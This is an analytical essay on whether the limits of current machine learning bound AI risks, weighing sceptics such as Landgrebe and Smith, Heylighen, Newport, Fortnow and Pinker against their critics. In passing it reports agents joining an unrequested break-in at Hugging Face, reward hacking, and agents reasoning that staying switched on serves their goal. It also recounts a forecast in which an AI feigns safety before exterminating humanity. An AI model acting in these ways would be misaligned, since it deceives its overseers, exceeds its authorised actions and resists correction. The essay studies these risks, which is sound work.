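# Do the Limits of Current Machine Learning Bound the Risks from AI?

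## How a limit on what AI can do becomes an argument about risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the field that studies the harms AI might cause, from wrong medical decisions to human extinction. A long-running dispute in the field is about whether the technology's weaknesses limit those harms. Current AI systems learn from statistical patterns in data, make errors that their developers cannot fully remove and, on most accounts, have no desires. Some writers conclude that such systems cannot cause the worst harms. Others reply that the weaknesses are temporary, that the harms do not depend on them, or that unreliability itself makes a machine dangerous.

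The sceptical claim is that a program that predicts words cannot take over the world. Several commentators made this claim in 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TechCentral.ie's opinion piece *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* responds that a language model has no mind, no memory and no model of the world, and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributes the fear to a habit of crediting machines with emotions and drives they lack. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) accepts that AI systems have gone on hacking sprees, but holds the people who ran them responsible.

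Each of these writers starts from a capability limit, which is something that a kind of AI system cannot do, or cannot do reliably. A bound argument is an argument that such a limit makes a given harmful scenario impossible or very unlikely over a given period.

### The four premises

Let L be a limit and S a harmful scenario. A bound argument then needs four premises:

1. Present AI systems have limit L.
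2. L holds for the whole system that people put to use, and not only for the model inside it.
3. S cannot happen unless AI has the ability that L removes.
4. L will last through the period in question.

If all four are true, S will not happen in that period. Few writers state all four, though the AI researcher Walid Saba came close in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Saba argues that anything that sets out to cause harm must follow a plan made of smaller goals, and must know it has achieved one goal before it moves to the next. To know that, it must be able to tell what has become true in the world, and Saba holds that language models cannot tell true from false. Here L is the inability to tell true from false, S is a deliberate campaign of destruction, and the steps about plans and goals support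 premise 3.

Saba also gives a reason to expect the limit to last. He attributes it to how neural networks are designed and trained, so larger networks of the same design would share it. The argument is weak at premise 2, because his "passive statistical mesh" is only the model on its own. When a program runs code the model has written and returns the error message to it, the next step can depend on whether the last one worked, regardless of what the model knows.

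Premise 3 is a claim about every route to S. An essay in the magazine Noema addresses this by listing checkpoints that any path to extinction by rogue AI would have to pass, even if the AI were better than humans at almost every cognitive task. Such a list supports the premise only to the extent that it is complete. For example, a limit on how independently AI can act rules out routes where AI acts alone, but not those where a person directs it.

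For premise 4, a limit that lasts ten years supports a conclusion only about those ten years. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written to rebut the sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many arguments that dangerous AI is too distant to worry about. They answer that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, which would make premise 4 less reassuring without refuting it.

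The argument also needs all four premises to be true at once. Someone who gives each a 90 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The other 34 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false, which is not the chance that S happens, because S has requirements of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same standard to arguments for catastrophe. An initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need separate evidence, and support for one step does not carry over to the others.

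### A model without memory inside a system with one

An argument that a limit on AI also limits its risk can fail even when the limit is real, as the complaint that AI "has no memory" shows. A conversation does not change the numbers that make up a language model, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Suppose an AI spends a week breaking into a company's computer network, and on Thursday it needs what it found on Monday. The model alone would not have that information. But a programmer can let the model write notes to a file and add the file's contents to the start of each new input, which gives the system as a whole a memory without changing the model.

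A file of notes is only a partial repair, because the notes may be wrong, they have to fit into the input, and reading them does not change the model. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its input, does not change its internal parameters. Even with the file, then, the argument that this limit bounds the risk might still hold for a scenario that requires an AI to keep acquiring new skills, but it does not hold for one that requires only recall.

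The example depends on the difference between a model and a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A Chinese court also had to draw this line in a case over AlienChat, an application that produced obscene material. It held the application's developers responsible, not the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour.

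### Training, text and agents

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, or weight. Training treats the desired behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next, so ordinary writing already contains the desired outputs and nobody has to label it.

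The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training the penalty for each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

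P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token a model generates depends on everything before it, so the model can use its own earlier output as working notes. Reasoning systems do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to this technique.

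Learning to predict the next word is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that have good results and penalise it for bad ones, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage and does not establish what the trained model can do, although critics such as Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus argue that learning from patterns leaves out something essential.

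An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and receives their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight. An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the goal and the record so far, and the model produces a command. The program then carries out the command on a computer and adds the result to the record for the next round.

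Researchers often summarise an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is how long the work would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours.

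### Four kinds of limit, and the evidence each one needs

Some limits are mathematical impossibilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) repeats a small example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders." Establishing such a limit requires a proof and a check that the proof's assumptions describe the systems people use. If both hold up, premise 4 is permanently secure, since no engineering can overturn the limit. The problem is usually premise 3. A system can do damage without being able to obey a paradoxical order, and Yampolskiy's example counts against safety, because it shows that literal obedience cannot give complete control. Theorems can also remove supposed limits. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network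 can represent any continuous function to any desired accuracy, though they do not show that training will find the right weights. Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do is as sweeping as an impossibility result, but it is not a theorem.

Other limits belong to one architecture or one way of training. Erden's main example is that a network tends to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. When researchers train a network on several tasks in sequence, its performance on the earlier ones drops sharply. When they mix the tasks, or replay stored examples of the old ones, performance holds up. So the network has room for all the tasks, and the method of training causes the loss. A claim about this kind of limit needs both a mechanism and an experiment showing that the limit appears or disappears when the design changes.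 The experiment also shows how the limit might be overcome. Erden considers replay impractical for an agent that meets millions of situations, since the store of old examples keeps growing, but that objection is about the resources replay requires, which can change.

The most familiar limits are failures observed in testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several on which most experts agreed: AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days, very reliably write text without false statements, do useful household work through robots, solve mathematical and scientific problems that call for new insight, or perform as well in languages with little online presence as in English. The evidence dates from before December 2025. METR's 16-hour figure, or two working days, came out five months later. Success on half of such tasks does not show that AI can now carry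 out multi-day projects independently, but that limit should already be stated with a date.

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have done too little elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected. These doubts matter most for inability arguments, in which a developer or evaluator argues that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do some specified harmful thing. Good evidence is also scarce. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment. Their overall verdict, "weakly plausible", is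 a grade of the evidence, not a probability. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn against treating it as a ceiling on more capable ones.

The remaining kind of limit is the absence of a property such as will or consciousness. wmbriggs, in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligent*, rests the whole case on the claim that computer models have no will, agency or intellect, and so will not take over the world. No benchmark can settle whether a model has these properties. The case needs a definition of the property, a theory of which things have it, and an argument that the harm requires it. Such cases tend to be weakest on the last of these. A chess program wins without any felt desire to win, because it picks moves that lead to winning positions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue similarly that badly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation or careless institutions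 can produce dangerous behaviour in a machine with no consciousness or hostility. The absence of will does count against one scenario, in which a machine turns on people out of resentment. A defender of the wider conclusion that AI will not take over the world would have to show that machines lack goal-directed behaviour as well as felt desire.

### The harms, by cause and scale

"AI risk" covers events that have little in common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them by cause and by severity. An argument that the limits of AI also limit its risks has to specify both, because a limit that prevents one harm may not prevent another.

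Faulty decisions are the most ordinary class of risk. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can reach 99 percent accuracy on a set of chest X-rays by learning which hospital watermarks go with which diagnoses. The shortcut fails in a hospital with different watermarks. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those in which people use it. The argument that AI's limits bound its risks fails here, because the limit itself causes the harm. If every clinic uses the same faulty model, an error that would have harmed a few patients in one clinic is repeated in all of them.

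In misuse, a person supplies the aim and often the plan, and AI supplies skill or labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and notes that criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use AI. Limits on an AI's knowledge or reliability can matter a good deal to the risk of misuse, but its lack of a will does not. Sceptics readily concede this, and the L.A. Times columnist, TechCentral.ie's writer and wmbriggs all say the danger comes from people.

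Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. TechCentral.ie's writer blames appalling computer security, and the L.A. Times columnist blames handlers who encouraged such behaviour and then stopped watching. Both may be right about what made the attack possible, but neither explanation implies that the handlers ordered it.

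Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Uuk and colleagues report a scale with three degrees. Deviation does little damage and is easy to interrupt, bounded loss of control does severe damage but can still be interrupted, and strict loss of control does severe damage and is hard to interrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, which they would have to combine over long periods in real environments. That judgement rests on the same evidence from before December 2025 as the report's list of limits, and it concerns AI that actively evades control. People can also lose control passively, by handing decisions to systems whose workings become too complex to oversee, even if those systems have no skill at deception.

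Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all real influence over the future. An argument that AI could cause extinction has to establish the most, because people live in scattered places and varied conditions. It has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere, and a limit on AI could rule out any of the abilities this would require. Disempowerment depends on fewer abilities that a limit could rule out. It could happen through gradual delegation, without any sudden disaster, and people can delegate decisions to a machine that makes mistakes and has no goals.

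## The case that present limits rule out the extreme scenarios

*AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. A superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, waits until its makers believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get in its way, it spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted such forecasts, quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He notes that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one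 in five and one in three.

Several writers think that some weakness of AI rules out the extreme scenarios. The boldest claim is that no machine will ever be intelligent. The most modest is that even an intelligent machine would need laboratories, factories and people, and could not speed them up much. The bolder claims would rule out more scenarios if true, but they are much harder to establish.

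### Machine intelligence as an impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) hold in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that it is impossible to engineer an intelligent machine. In their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they conclude that people need not fear such a machine.

They begin by raising the standard for intelligence. A common definition among AI researchers, from Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by the reward it can collect across many environments:

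Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Landgrebe and Smith object that algorithms built on this definition still cannot adapt as termites do when they colonise a house. They prefer a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, under which an agent must move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce.

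Such an agent has to deal with weather, animals and people. These are complex systems, which Landgrebe and Smith contrast with logic systems such as engines, computers and the neural networks that run on them. A logic system has a fixed set of variables and works the same way wherever it is. Over a long enough time, it also passes through its possible states in predictable proportions, a property called ergodicity. A complex system has none of these features. It gains new variables, as when a child learns to swim, and its surroundings change how its parts interact. Watching it for longer does not reveal stable proportions. For example, patterns appear among children in a playground, but they can change at any moment and for many reasons.

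The argument then runs as follows:

1. To build an agent that copes with complex systems, engineers need a mathematical model of how those systems behave.
2. They cannot write the model by hand, because equations need a fixed list of variables and a complex system keeps adding to the list.
3. They cannot obtain the model by machine learning either. Learning from data works when the examples are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, and a non-ergodic process has no stable distribution to sample from.
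4. So no engineered agent can reach the intelligence of a bee, and human intelligence is further out of reach still.

Landgrebe and Smith used step 3 to predict that a model trained on recorded conversations, which come from complex systems, would soon fail in ways no person would. They called a machine that could respond spontaneously over a longer conversation "unreachable", and noted that chatbots still could not smoothly book a flight. Five years later Heylighen (2026), a sceptic about AI catastrophe, describes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* long and deep conversations with language models on practically any topic, in language virtually indistinguishable from an expert's. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the models still fail sooner or later. But models now hold conversations that they had expected the lack of a perfectly representative sample to prevent.

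The fullest criticism comes from Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot", that nobody currently knows any mathematics that would model a complex system and that no such mathematics could exist. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith assert that no such mathematics could exist, but their evidence supports only the claim that nobody knows any. The halting problem is an example of a true impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They write of "known" and "existing" mathematics, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution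 that would be needed. In their 2021 paper, they even allow that suitable methods might appear if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs a perfect model. Copying how a brain works is a different task from producing the same results, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. People drive cars with incomplete knowledge of the road, and a self-driving car that still had serious accidents would be an improvement if it had fewer than they do. He compares the argument to claiming that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

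Landgrebe and Smith's case rests mainly on premise 4 of the bound argument, that the limit will last. If they were right, AI would never outthink people in the open world, and *AI 2027* would fail at its first step. But they have not justified the step from "no known mathematics" to "never". Premise 3 is also doubtful for many harms. As Rapaport remarks, a machine that missed a pun or misread an emergency might still "rule the world". Landgrebe and Smith also classify computers as logic systems, so their argument gives no reason to think that AI would be bad at attacking them.

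### The frame problem and the all-conquering optimiser

Heylighen accepts that language models are remarkably intelligent, but he denies that an intelligent machine would become a relentless maximiser. The best-known example of such a maximiser comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent AI that is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

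Two ideas make the example seem possible. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, including a foolish one. Instrumental convergence holds that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer, a system will usually achieve more if it stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing the goal. If both ideas are right, an AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

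Heylighen thinks the frame problem defeats both of them. AI researchers first met it when trying to describe actions in formal logic. A robot that moves a cup has to know that the cup's position has changed, but also that the colour of the walls, the number of chairs and endless other facts have not. More broadly, the frame problem is how to work out what is relevant to a decision without first examining everything.

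An ideal maximiser would score every possible outcome using a formula called a utility function, then pick the action with the best expected score. If 24 yes-or-no factors affect the outcome, there are 2²⁴ combinations to score, or about 17 million. With 300 factors there are more than 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real decisions involve a vast number of factors, which cannot be scored separately because their effects depend on one another, so no physical computer could do the whole calculation.

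Living things survive by ignoring almost everything. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out what eating it would do. Its dislike of the taste evolved as a substitute for natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated animals that ate poison. Heylighen counts such built-in preferences as values. Language models, he argues, have picked up values as well as knowledge from human writing, which lets them focus on what is relevant. He concludes that intelligence and values cannot be independent, because an intelligence without values would have no way to narrow its search. If no system can compute a realistic utility function, no system can derive a plan for world conquest from one.

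The frame problem is a serious obstacle for a machine that tries to score every outcome. But if language models have learned to judge relevance, as Heylighen says, they avoid this obstacle. His conclusion then depends on whether a sense of what is relevant brings good goals with it, and there is reason to doubt that. A burglar and a security consultant both need to know that the alarm matters and the wallpaper does not, and both can learn this from human writing. Heylighen himself says that language models take their goals from users' prompts. The same model could then help either of them, unless its training leads it to refuse, and this limited kind of orthogonality is enough for misuse.

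The frame problem does not affect a weaker version of instrumental convergence. An agent does not need to score every possible future to work out that it cannot finish a job once it is switched off. That takes one step of reasoning, and human writing is full of examples. Heylighen also accepts that reward hacking, where a system in training finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designers intended, is a real problem. Such a system pursues the wrong target quite effectively without anything close to a complete utility function.

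Heylighen's remaining argument is that language models have no motive to compete with humans or dominate them. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and evolution has given it an urge to survive, whereas a language model produces text for other people and has no body to maintain. That is a good reason not to expect an animal's survival instinct. However, his claim is about language models "as such", and premise 2 requires the limit to hold for the whole system. Developers also train models to complete tasks and place them in agents that work towards a goal for hours. Staying in operation can help such an agent reach its goal even if it has no instinct to survive.

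The frame problem makes premise 4 very secure, since no future computer will score 10⁹⁰ outcomes one by one either. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, that catastrophe requires a maximiser of this kind. If that were true, the paperclip scenario would be impossible, as would any other in which AI calculates the best use of all the matter on Earth. But the AI in *AI 2027* only has to plan better than its human opponents, who face the frame problem too.

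### Language models as a dead end

One can expect machine intelligence to arrive some day and still doubt that language models will lead to it. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this case during the alarm about AI in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces that alarm to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then estimated that AI had more than a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade.

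Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it would require many technical innovations, and that making language models larger would not be nearly enough. He offers little argument for that last claim, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long made one. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text lacks a proper model of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that human-level intelligence will need a different design. LeCun works on such designs himself, so his objection is to language models, not to intelligent machines in general.

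AI companies reply that the models will produce the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with technical details. But the idea's age is not evidence against it. If AI can speed up AI research even moderately, a system that is "many innovations away" could arrive sooner than that phrase suggests.

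A reader's comment under Newport's post makes a similar point with ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that does not rely on language. The reader writes that the best models could not score above 2 percent early in 2026 but had completely solved the test by September. Another reader objects that benchmarks are self-contained tests of knowledge and do not measure raw intelligence. That may be so, but a rise like the one the first reader describes should make anyone cautious about estimating how many years models will take to gain the abilities they lack.

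Newport's case depends on premise 4, and it requires the limit to last only for the next few years, which is much easier to defend than "never". The case also covers only language models. He stresses that AI is not limited to language models, and that the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with them. A limit on language models therefore does not limit a system that combines them with something else. Rapaport agrees that statistical learning by itself will not produce general intelligence, and he recommends combining language models with programs that represent common sense in explicit symbols.

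If Newport is right, larger language models will not bring about *AI 2027* or any other scenario that needs superintelligence, but they could still cause a good deal of damage. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and gives the example of the July attack on Hugging Face, which he blames on OpenAI's negligence. He still wants outside intervention in AI companies because he thinks that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way.

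### Machines that want nothing

Another argument is that AI would have no reason to attack, however capable it became. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes it in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it. But he thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed set of simple instructions, and he argues that such a device doesn't want anything.

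Fortnow argues that this description fits even modern AI, however intricate it seems. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given property, except for trivial properties that every program has or none does. Simple instructions can thus produce behaviour that nobody can work out from the code, so our failure to understand a program is no evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, Fortnow attributes this to its training rather than to independent agency.

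By Fortnow's account, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people can reason about an advanced AI as though it had wants, not that it really has them. He objects that this substitutes metaphor for mechanism, but a metaphor can still give correct predictions. If training has produced a mechanism that keeps finding ways past obstacles to a result, a prediction that it will get past the next one may well be right, whatever is going on inside it. Commenters on his post raised versions of this reply to Fortnow. Some asked what human brains do that is not computation. Another mentioned sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with users, as behaviour that may be easier to predict by treating the model as if it had aims.

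Fortnow grants that a hostile AI could succeed, so his argument for a bound rests entirely on the part of premise 3 about motive, which is that extinction by AI would require desires AI does not have. If he is right, this rules out any scenario in which AI turns on people for its own purposes, but not those in which the purpose comes from training or instructions. It also leaves open malicious misuse and misplaced trust, which worry Fortnow more.

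Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also gives little credence to the idea that AI is about to act in its own interests, but it warns more strongly about harm. Its two writers, long-standing critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, see little evidence of volition in the Hugging Face attack, but they add that software need not be autonomous, let alone self-aware, "to do terrible damage". Franzen is similarly less worried about AI killing all of humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. So AI's lack of desires does more to narrow down who might cause harm than to reduce how much harm is possible.

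### Experiments, factories and people

Even an intelligent AI with dangerous aims would have to gather information and carry out its plans, and it could do neither by thinking alone.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. One of his reasons, which Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and AI, and ends in omniscience. Alexander replies that his own argument requires only that models keep getting more intelligent and at some point pass humans.

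Pinker's point about experiment matters most where experiments are slow. A laboratory improving a vaccine might need one week to plan each round of experiments and three weeks to grow cultures and measure the results, so twelve rounds would take 48 weeks. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than the staff would cut the planning to about ten minutes a round, but the twelve rounds would still take 36 weeks. An AI that thought a million times faster would save almost nothing more. The same arithmetic applies to developing a weapon, a robot or a new kind of power station. Construction, mining and shipping would add further delays, however good the design.

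A weak point in this bottleneck argument is the number of rounds it assumes. A more intelligent system might choose its experiments better, or predict some results from existing data, and so need four rounds instead of twelve. It might also run many experiments at once if they did not depend on each other's results, but that would take more laboratories, staff and supplies, which are harder to obtain and hide. How far intelligence can replace experiment probably varies greatly between fields, and Pinker's general principle does not settle it for any of them.

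The L.A. Times column adds some evidence that an extinction plan would depend on people. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, examined three possible means of extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. All three required human action, and whoever tried to use them would still have to "overcome significant constraints". The columnist takes this as a reason to dismiss the danger, but the RAND researchers wrote that they could not rule out extinction threats. Vermeer describes forecasts of extinction as prophecies because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. A confident forecast that the constraints will always hold would also depend on such assumptions.

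The bottleneck argument supports premise 3. A sudden takeover would require knowledge and equipment that AI cannot get by thinking, or quickly by any other means. If this argument is sound, it excludes the fastest scenarios, such as one in which an AI goes from a computer in a laboratory to control of the world in a few days, or perfects a pathogen by reasoning alone. It does not exclude slower ones. The AI in *AI 2027* waits to attack until people trust it and it has factories across the prairies, and by then the bottlenecks can no longer delay it.

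Attacks on software are another exception, because an agent can try a way into a computer system, see within seconds whether it worked, and try another. It needs no laboratory and, once someone has given it computing power and network access, little further help from people. Slow feedback therefore offers the least protection against the cyber disorder that Newport expects.

Pinker takes some risks from AI seriously. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter, lists them as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints. He argues that talk of doom does not help with any of them, and that the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. According to the report, he also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to be so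 reckless in releasing their products.

An experienced sceptic misjudged how far the limits of language models would move, and his concession should trouble anyone who relies on their present limits. It does less harm to his point about experiments, which would apply even to a far more capable system. But the obstacle he describes only partly protects against the risks he lists. In bioterrorism, for example, a person supplies the laboratory, the materials and the willingness to use them, so the AI does not have to obtain anyone's cooperation.

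## The case that present limits give little protection

People who reject the sceptics' reassurance do so for two reasons that are hard to reconcile. Some expect AI to outgrow its weaknesses, or think the weaknesses would never have prevented a disaster. Others think the weaknesses are what makes AI dangerous. Yampolskiy is in the first group. In 2021, before his longer survey with Ambartsoumean, he published a shorter one that lists, among the sceptical objections he had yet to analyse, the claim that the real threat is AI "being too dumb and making mistakes". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised language models for years, believes something close to that, and it alarms him. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he compares current agents to cars with defective brakes and wants the US government to order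 a recall.

### Ceilings that are too high to help

Some sceptics expect a ceiling on what AI can do, perhaps because of the physics of computation or because software becomes too complex to improve. Yampolskiy answers that a ceiling above human ability would not remove the danger. A ceiling on a kind of AI prevents a particular harm only if it is below the level of ability that the harm requires, so proving that a ceiling exists is not enough. The speed of light limits how fast a car can travel, for example, but a car can kill a pedestrian at a tiny fraction of that speed.

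Human ability is only a rough guide to H. For fraud, H is well below the best that humans can do, because people of ordinary talent run successful frauds. It may be much higher for a takeover, since nobody has ever conquered the whole world. The comparison has to be made separately for each harm.

Yampolskiy answers several other objections by arguing that the property AI lacks does not matter. He considers consciousness irrelevant because an AI does not have to experience anything to be dangerous. It does not need a body, because with internet access it could hire people, pay them in digital currency, operate connected devices or have DNA synthesised. When sceptics call machine learning mere statistics, he replies that one could also describe human crime as the interaction of neurotransmitters and ion channels. He answers those who would switch a dangerous AI off by pointing out that nobody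 has managed to switch off computer viruses, which are malicious programs of very low ability.

The reply about bodies shows that an AI without a body could cause harm, but not that it could do so easily. Each person the AI hires can refuse, make mistakes or tell the police. The comparison with computer viruses also has a weakness, because a virus is small enough to run on almost any computer, while the largest AI models need data centres.

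Yampolskiy's reply to people who think superintelligence is impossible is much worse. He notes that most of them still give it some tiny probability, and says that even the tiniest probability matters a great deal when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. But an infinite stake makes every non-zero probability decisive, so the same calculation would justify unlimited spending against any imaginable disaster, including failing to build a superintelligence that would have saved us.

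The longer survey also mixes weaker and stronger replies. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, has objected that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that the apocalypse would be prevented if any one of them failed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this kind of argument incorrect because AI is already harmful, but that doesn't answer Shermer's objection, which was about an apocalypse. They respond better to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of rules of thumb, with no neat principle for engineers to discover. They reply that even if this is true, a machine that had mastered all our rules of thumb would be dangerous.

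### Eighty percent of the variance

In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander accepts that progress will level off some day, but he knows of no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, whether at today's level or just short of human ability. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-6 has been better than the last, so he assumes by default that the next ones will be too.

Pinker objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate. Alexander responds that abilities rise together in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. He cites evidence of similar factors in rats and primates. For AI, he cites research which he says found that a single general intelligence factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark".

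The research is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks that covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Then they applied principal component analysis. Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method looks for the weighted average of the columns that spreads the models out the most, which is the first component. The share of the variance it explains is

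variance of the models along that component ÷ sum of the variances of all the columns

Ruan and colleagues found that the first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Two more components, one emphasising mathematics and programming and the other mainly programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

Alexander has the number right, but it is a share of the variance in the whole table and does not apply to "any benchmark". Suppose the eight columns varied equally, and the factor explained 95 percent of the variance in six of them and 35 percent in the other two. The overall share would be (6 × 95 + 2 × 35) ÷ 8, or 80 percent, although the factor would explain little about two of the eight abilities. Ruan and colleagues stress that the result also depends on which models and tests go into the table. They mention one earlier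 analysis in which a single factor explained 85 percent of performance on two leaderboards, and another in which it took three factors to explain 82 percent on a different set of tests.

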